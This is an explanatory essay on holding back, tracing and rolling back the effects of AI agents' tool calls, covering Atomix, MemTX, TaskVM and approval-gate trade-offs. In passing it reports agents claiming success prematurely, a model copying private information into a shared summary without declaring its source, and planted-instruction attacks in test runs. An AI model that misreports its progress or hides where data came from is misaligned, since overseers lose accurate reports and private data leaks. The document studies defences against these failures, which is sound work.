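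A small test can't establish that the rate is acceptable. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.1%, an operator would need about 3,000 independent actions with no cases, because 0.999 to the power of 2,995 is just under 0.05. Yang and colleagues audited 35 rollbacks that DART had allowed and found none unsafe. Even if those were a random sample, the result would rule out only rates above about 8%. The researchers also wrote the audit standards themselves. Auditing an operator's labels would be slower, since someone would have to trace each action to the people and programs that used its result.

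Labelling errors are unlikely to be independent. If a tool has the wrong label, every call to it may be mislabelled. Suppose these errors cause an operator no problems in 99 months out of every 100, and 1,000 problems in the other. The average is ten a month, but this is much worse than having ten every month, because the supplier's staff could phone ten customers in a morning but not a thousand.

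### Acting freely or asking first

If a policy lets agents act freely whenever an action is labeled "reversible", all ten of those cases happen without anyone reviewing them first. The policy can also make the label less accurate. If people stop checking an agent's work because its actions are supposedly easy to undo, they will take longer to notice a mistake, and more people will have used the result by then.

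Asking about everything also has serious drawbacks. Answering 10,000 questions at 30 seconds each would take about 83 hours and prevent at most ten cases. Fokou warns of approval fatigue, in which people who receive many harmless requests start approving them by reflex. The Parallax software therefore limits how many requests it sends and refuses any that nobody answers within five minutes.

Stricter automatic checks have a similar drawback. With Fokou's strictest settings, the software blocked all 280 simulated attacks but also 18 of 50 legitimate actions. With the default settings, it let three attacks through and blocked no legitimate actions.

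Saving more copies may not do much to reduce how often the operator is asked for approval. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs with a simulated version of their gate that skipped the question when it could save a copy of a private file before the agent added to it. Of 59 such additions, 15 qualified, but only one was in an ordinary run, so the number of questions in ordinary runs fell from 1,904 to 1,903. The other 14 were in runs where an attacker had planted instructions, which is where an operator would most want to be asked. The recorded tasks involved few file edits, so saving copies would probably help more with an agent that edits files often.

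The two-worlds argument also applies to a human reviewer who sees only the call and its arguments, because that reviewer is judging from local information too. The supplier's stock manager knows about the marketplace, but an engineer on night duty may not. A question is more useful if it goes to someone who knows who uses the data, or if it includes a list of the known readers.

One way to decide when to ask is to compare the average benefit with the cost. Let *q* be the chance that a call ends in serious residue, *L* the loss if it does, *d* the chance that the reviewer would stop it, and *c* the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile when

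*d* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

If *q* is 0.1%, a question takes 50 cents' worth of staff time, and an attentive reviewer stops half of the bad calls, asking is worthwhile only when the loss would exceed $1,000. If the reviewer is tired and stops only a tenth of them, the threshold rises to $5,000. Unnecessary questions tire reviewers and so reduce the value of the necessary ones. The formula uses averages, so it isn't suitable for a loss that the company couldn't survive, and *q* will often be little more than a guess.

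Still, it shows why a "reversible" label shouldn't be enough on its own to let an agent act without asking. The supplier could reasonably let its agent correct the count for a cheap box of screws without asking, but the agent should ask the stock manager before changing the count for roof trusses, because a builder might plan a week's work around them.

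## Holding effects back and tracing them afterwards

Whether anyone can undo an action often depends on what happens after it, so a gate may have too little information to decide. An operator can respond by holding the action's effects back for a while, or by letting the action go ahead and recording what comes to depend on it. The record helps someone find and repair the damage if the action proves to be a mistake.

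### Releasing effects when a task is complete

Atomix, the software by Mohammadi and colleagues that runs an agent's tool calls as transactions, holds some effects back. Most agent frameworks treat a change as final once the tool returns a result. With Atomix, a tool can run first and its effect can become final later. A developer decides which calls belong to one transaction, usually those that serve a single purpose, such as booking a trip. Each transaction then goes through these steps:

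1. An adapter, which is a small program in front of each tool, records what the call reads and what it may change. It also classifies the effect, which determines whether the tool runs at once or waits.
2. When no call is still running, the program that directs the agent seals the transaction. If another read or effect turns up after that, Atomix aborts the transaction.
3. The sealed transaction waits until no earlier transaction can still affect anything it has read or would change.
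4. Atomix checks whether anything the agent read has changed since. If so, it aborts the transaction and tries again with the current values.
5. If nothing has changed, Atomix releases the effects it was holding and accepts the others as final. If the transaction aborts, Atomix discards the held effects and runs compensations for those that have already happened.

The waiting rule in step 3 uses numbers that put transactions in order. Let *e*(*T*) be the number of transaction *T*. For each resource *r*, such as a hotel booking, Atomix keeps a marker called frontier(*r*). The marker can move up to a number only when every lower-numbered transaction that touches *r* has finished. *T* may commit when

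frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*)

for every resource *r* that it has read or would change. If transaction 7 is still working on a hotel booking that transaction 8 has read, the booking's marker can't pass 7, so transaction 8 waits. A transaction that touches only a car rental doesn't have to wait for either of them.

### A holiday booking

Mohammadi and colleagues use the example of an agent that reserves a hotel, a car and a flight, then e-mails the customer a confirmation. Suppose the hotel and car bookings succeed but the airline refuses the flight.

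| Call | What happens at first | If every booking succeeds | If the flight fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Atomix books it and passes on the hotel's confirmation | The booking becomes final | Atomix cancels it, perhaps for a fee |
| Car | Atomix books it and passes on the rental firm's confirmation | The booking becomes final | Atomix cancels it |
| Flight | Atomix asks the airline for a seat | The booking becomes final | There is nothing to cancel |
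| E-mail | Atomix holds it and returns a notice that it is queued | Atomix sends it | Atomix discards it |

The customer never receives a confirmation for a trip that isn't happening. The hold works well here because the agent doesn't need the result of the e-mail to finish its task. If the next step depended on the customer's reply, the agent would have to send the e-mail before the transaction could end.

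The reservations have no such protection, because an effect classed as reversible can be visible to outsiders before Atomix cancels it. The hotel may also keep a cancellation fee. Atomix does report such leftover costs to the operator as unresolved, rather than logging the cancellation as clean.

Atomix also can't make two held irreversible calls succeed or fail together unless the outside services support that themselves. If a transaction ends with a payment and an e-mail, Atomix releases the payment first and then the e-mail. It can retry the e-mail and report which effects went out, but if the e-mail fails permanently, the payment has already gone through.

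### Tests of Atomix

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on simulated retail customer-service tasks while deliberately causing tool calls to fail. Some calls timed out, some ran twice, and some took effect but never returned a reply. A task counted as a clean success only if the agent completed it and left no duplicates, residue or failed compensations.

In a separate test, the agent prepared an e-mail and the transaction then failed for one of five reasons, such as a timeout or an outdated read. Any e-mail that still went out was invalid. The table shows the results for Atomix and four alternatives.

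| Method | Clean success, 10% of calls faulty | Clean success, 30% of calls faulty | Invalid e-mails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 73% | 57% | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay (restore a saved state and run the steps again) | 63% | 53% | 200 |
| Provisional calls that the agent later confirms or cancels | 40% | 3% | 0 |
| Compensation alone | 37% | 7% | 400 |
| No protection | 27% | 0% | 500 |

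At the higher fault rate, six of the seven alternatives tested succeeded in 0% to 7% of runs. The seventh, checkpoint replay, did about as well as Atomix. Each percentage comes from 30 runs, so 57% and 53% are 17 and 16 successes. A larger comparison of Atomix and checkpoint replay at the 10% fault rate, with 114 runs each, also found no clear difference.

In the e-mail test, Atomix sent no invalid messages, but checkpoint replay sent some because it reran calls after a failure, much as a restored agent can pay the same person twice. All the methods delivered all 500 valid e-mails, so Atomix didn't avoid invalid ones by blocking everything. In a further test, four agents worked on shared orders and 30% of calls were faulty. Atomix finished cleanly in 65% of runs and checkpoint replay in 25%, although three other methods came within three percentage points of Atomix.

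The results are good evidence that holding an e-mail prevents it from being sent if its transaction fails. They don't show how much Atomix would improve an ordinary business's agents, because these fault rates are far higher than a working system should have and Mohammadi and colleagues built their own versions of the alternatives.

The zero result also depends on correct classification. When the researchers deliberately misclassified the e-mail, 300 of the 500 invalid messages went out, so a classification error can defeat the hold completely.

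Atomix also doesn't check whether the agent's action makes sense, which is a more serious limit for hidden irreversibility. If every booking succeeds but the agent writes the wrong departure date in the confirmation, Atomix still sends the confirmation to the customer. In a test of 22 attempts to commit actions with invalid content, Atomix let all of them through. Adding a check written for the purpose stopped them all.

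The same applies to the building supplier's stock count. Adding 100 to a count of 40 is a well-formed change, so Atomix doesn't delay it if no earlier transaction is using the count. The supplier would have to write its own check, for example one that compares each increase with the morning's delivery notes.

Atomix is better at reporting what a cancellation left behind. The researchers made some compensations fail and compared Atomix's report on each of 600 transactions with the true outcome. At the highest failure rate, 43 transactions had residue, and Atomix identified every one. In another run with this reporting turned off, the system reported all 600 as clean, although 36 had residue.

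### A fixed delay

A simpler remedy is to hold every effect for a set time. Many e-mail programs do this for a few seconds after the user presses Send, and Brown and Patterson's e-mail store holds back its final failure notices for hours. A timer needs no record of what each call reads. It also gives people a chance to notice a mistake, whereas Atomix may release a mistaken change almost immediately.

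But a timer runs out whether or not the task has succeeded. If the airline takes 15 minutes to refuse the flight, a 10-minute timer will already have released the confirmation e-mail. An operator could combine the two methods by waiting for the bookings to succeed and then holding the e-mail for a few more minutes.

Suppose the building supplier holds every change its agent makes to the stock count for ten minutes before writing it to the shared database. The agent makes its mistake at 09:00, as before. The table shows when each effect would occur, depending on when someone catches the error and cancels or reverses the change.

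| Effect of the wrong count | No hold, caught at 09:08 | Ten-minute hold, caught at 09:08 | Ten-minute hold, caught at 09:40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warehouse-booking service receives it | 09:00 | Never | 09:10 |
| The marketplace copies it | 09:05 | Never | By 09:15 |
| The salesperson promises 60 units | Never | Never | 09:30 |
| The builder turns down the other supplier | Never | Never | 09:35 |

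If someone catches the error at 09:08, the hold prevents the message to the warehouse service and the copy on the marketplace. It doesn't affect the salesperson's promise, which a rollback at 09:08 would have prevented anyway. So the hold is most useful against programs that read a change within minutes and messages that nobody can recall.

If nobody catches the error until 09:40, the hold spares the marketplace's shoppers a few minutes of wrong stock figures but doesn't prevent the promise. The hold may even delay the discovery, because people often find a wrong figure by seeing it, and they can't see it during the hold. If someone takes 40 minutes to notice an odd count, they will notice it at 09:50 instead of 09:40. Someone therefore needs to review the waiting changes during the hold, or a program needs to check them against other records.

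Even with a review, a ten-minute hold may be too short. Suppose reviewers find errors at random times, after 40 minutes on average. The chance that they find a given error within *h* minutes is 1 − e^(−*h*/40), which is about 22% for a ten-minute hold and 53% for a half-hour hold. To catch 90% of errors, the supplier would have to hold every change for about an hour and a half. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to notice its agent's access to the Medicare portal, which is longer than any practical hold.

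### The cost of waiting

A hold also delays every correct change. If 2% of the agent's changes are mistakes, 1,000 changes include 20 mistakes. On the assumptions above, a ten-minute hold would stop four or five of them, but it would also delay the 980 correct changes by ten minutes each, a total of about 163 hours.

A late entry can do the same kind of harm as a wrong one. Suppose the count is 40 and the agent correctly records a sale of 35. During the hold, everyone else still sees 40 units, and a salesperson may promise 30 of them when only five remain.

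The supplier can avoid this by holding increases but releasing decreases at once. If an increase is late, the supplier may lose a sale because staff don't yet know a delivery has arrived, but they won't promise goods that don't exist. This rule would still have held the mistaken addition of 100. It wouldn't help with a mistaken decrease, though the supplier is more likely to lose business from that error than to break a promise.

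A hold can also erase someone else's work. Suppose the agent reads a count of 40 at 09:00, correctly records a delivery of 100, and leaves an instruction to set the count to 140, which a timer holds until 09:10. A colleague records a sale of 15 at 09:05. When the timer releases the instruction, the count becomes 140 instead of 125. The supplier can prevent this by storing the change as "add 100" or, as Atomix does, by checking whether the count has changed before releasing the instruction.

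Delays add up when one step depends on another. An agent that makes six changes, each of which needs the previous one to be visible, would take an extra hour. Atomix's waits are much shorter because they depend on other transactions, not on a clock. In Mohammadi and colleagues' tests, agents working on different orders didn't wait at all. When 64 agents shared one lock, they waited an average of 2.4 seconds per task.

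### Recording where a belief came from

Holding an effect back helps only while the hold lasts. After that, someone has to find what the mistake has influenced, including saved notes such as the purchasing agent's, which may not mention the wrong count.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, describe a memory system for groups of agents that records which notes derive from which. Each note also carries its source, the writer's confidence, the period for which it is valid and a list of who may read it. A new note starts as tentative, and other agents normally don't see it until it has passed four checks:

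- The writer is confident enough in the note, or its source is highly trusted.
- The note is valid at the current time.
- It doesn't conflict with an existing note. If it does, the system considers which note is newer and which source has more authority.
- None of the notes it derives from is awaiting withdrawal.

In Li and colleagues' example, a lookup tool wrongly reports to a refund agent that order 841 qualifies for a refund, and the agent saves this as a belief. Another note, summarising the customer's account, is then based on that belief, and an agent may pay the refund. When someone withdraws the belief, MemTX follows the recorded links and deals with each item according to its type.

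| Item derived from the withdrawn belief | What MemTX does |
|---|---|
| Another belief | Withdraws it |
| Summary, customer profile or shared copy | Takes it out of use until someone rebuilds it from sound sources |
| Action that someone can reverse | Records that it needs compensation |
| Irreversible action | Records it as a lasting effect |

MemTX would handle the purchasing agent's note well. If the agent recorded that the note came from the stock count, withdrawing the count would also withdraw the note, however the note was worded. But MemTX only records that an action needs compensation, and someone else has to carry out the compensation. It also can't list a decision not to reorder, because there is no action for the links to lead to.

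### Blocking actions while notes are tentative

MemTX also has a gate for irreversible calls, which blocks a refund while the belief behind it is still tentative. The agent has to commit or abandon the belief before it can try again.

The gate is cruder than this example suggests, because it doesn't check which notes a call relies on. It blocks an irreversible call if any tentative note from outside the agent's starting view of the memory is pending, even an unrelated one. For transactions at the highest risk level, it also requires the starting view to contain at least one note approved for use in actions, but that note can be unrelated to the call too. An agent could therefore have to wait because a colleague is drafting a note about something else, and then pay a refund based on a committed belief that is wrong.

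### Tests of MemTX

Li and colleagues wrote 90 test cases with simulated tools. Sixty contain a trap, such as a polluted tool result or an outdated note that arrives late, and 30 are ordinary tasks that an overcautious system would fail. They also wrote 56 harder cases, most of which combine several traps. The table compares MemTX with the best of eight alternatives for each model.

| Model | MemTX, main cases | Best alternative, main cases | MemTX, harder cases | Best alternative, harder cases |
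|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6% | 82.2% | 87.5% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.1% | 67.8% | 51.8% | 44.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94.4% | 83.3% | 89.3% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92.2% | 81.1% | 91.1% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 77.8% | 92.9% | 76.8% |

With GPT-5.5, the strongest of these models, MemTX had no advantage on the main cases but did much better on the harder ones. In 24 further tests, agents decided on refunds using the beliefs each system had committed. With MemTX, agents never took an irreversible action based on a wrong value, whichever model they used. With the best alternative for each model, they did so in 12.5% to 25% of the tests.

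These are strong results, but the tests suit MemTX. Its designers wrote the cases, built each type of harder case around a component of their system, and wrote most of the competing versions themselves. They argue that no existing test covered these failures, which is a fair reason to write a new one. Still, someone else should repeat the comparison.

They also checked by computer whether a withdrawal reaches every recorded descendant. The check covered about 5.5 million possible states of a small memory, with four notes and three simultaneous transactions, and found no state in which it failed to. An earlier round had exposed a bug in which aborting a transaction missed some descendants.

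The guarantee covers only recorded links. In one type of harder case, an agent copies private information into a shared summary. Every system failed all of these cases with every model. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 copied the content without declaring its source, so MemTX had no link to check. Similarly, a database has no record of the link when a user retypes a figure from the screen.

Retries caused another failure. MemTX correctly rejected an outdated note, but the agent submitted it again in a new transaction. That transaction's starting view already included the newer note, so MemTX no longer detected that the outdated one was late. With three of the five models, none of the systems kept the outdated notes out.

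MemTX also assumes that each tool is either reversible or not. Li and colleagues point out that a refund may be reversible until the payment settles and irreversible afterwards. A repair list that labels the refund as reversible could therefore be wrong by the time someone reads it.

### How rarely researchers build rollback

Systems that can repair an agent's memory are still unusual. Ding and colleagues found that only 27 of the 435 works in their survey, or about 6%, offer any way to roll back decisions that stored information has affected. By comparison, 269 deal with retrieving information and 200 with writing it. None of the 435 reports how often recovery succeeds after stored information is corrupted, or what resources it requires.

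The count of 27 combines three different abilities: restoring an agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world. The last matters most to people outside the system, but it is the rarest, according to Ding and colleagues.

The survey isn't a random sample, so the 6% doesn't describe all research on agents. But the researchers searched for work on rollback and related subjects, including in the database literature, which should have raised the number. The share of works with rollback grew from zero in 2023 to just under 10% in 2026. MemTX, which appeared a month after the survey, does report how well its repairs work, though only in simulation.

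### Showing what an undo will leave behind

A record of lasting effects is useful only if the person pressing "undo" sees it. TaskVM, the interface that Yang and colleagues describe in *Task-State Governance*, shows a preview before a rollback that lists the steps the system can restore or replay and marks the effects for which it has no automatic compensation. The interface also locks items that nobody can restore, such as a completed payment, with a badge explaining why.

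For each item in a task, TaskVM shows the value the user wants, any value that must stay the same and the value currently on the screen. After the agent acts, a verifier checks a fresh screenshot, so the agent's report isn't enough to mark a step as done. This helps with the common problem of agents claiming success too early. In the tests, the verifier ran in separate calls that didn't include the agent's conversation, but it used the same model as the agent, so the two could still make the same mistake. A screen may also show a changed booking before the airline has processed the refund, as Yang and colleagues note.

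In automated tests, TaskVM restored the earlier state in four of the six trials that called for it. Two ordinary agents, one tested in three such trials and the other in five, never restored it because they had no command for doing so. Rollback also caused the only failure in a set of 18 harder tests. The compensation had to happen within a limited signing period, and the confirming click could come at the wrong moment.

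The 37-person study gives some idea of how users respond. Participants watched the same recorded agent runs in both TaskVM and a chat window.

| Measure | TaskVM | Chat window |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of control over recovery, from 1 to 7 | 5.56 | 4.63 |
| Trust in the agent, from 1 to 7 | 5.54 | 4.36 |
| People who used rollback | 11 | 2 |
| Correct answers about what had happened | 85% | 73% |
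| Successful interventions when action was needed | 12 of 35 | 12 of 35 |

Participants used rollback 17 times in TaskVM, 13 of them in tasks where they hadn't been asked to, so people evidently want the feature when they can see it. They also answered questions about the state of the task more accurately with TaskVM than with the other interface, but only eight people answered such questions with both, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

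Yang and colleagues treat the equal success rates in the last row as a sign that neither interface made it easier for people to intervene. But the equal rates also mean that people felt more in control without correcting the agent any more often. Their confidence in their answers averaged about 70% with both interfaces, but only 57% of people got every question right with TaskVM and 45% with the chat window.

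The study didn't compare versions with and without the rollback preview, so it doesn't show how much the preview contributed to these results. Participants used the whole interface, including its editable values, progress display and checkpoints. Whether people read the warning about lasting effects, or change their minds because of it, remains untested.

TaskVM also builds its recovery plan only from the agent's own completed actions. For the stock count, the plan could show that the agent added 100 and that subtracting 100 would correct the error. It wouldn't include the salesperson's promise, because the agent didn't make it.

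A supplier that kept a list of the count's readers could show its staff a more useful preview at 09:40:

- The count will change from 125 to 25, and the sale of 15 will remain.
- The marketplace listing will correct itself within five minutes, but any orders it has accepted will stand.
- The purchasing agent's note that the product is well stocked will not change.
- One salesperson has opened this record since 09:00.

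The last line requires a log of reads, which many databases don't keep by default. With that log, the supplier could phone the salesperson, learn about the builder and start arranging the missing 35 units that morning.
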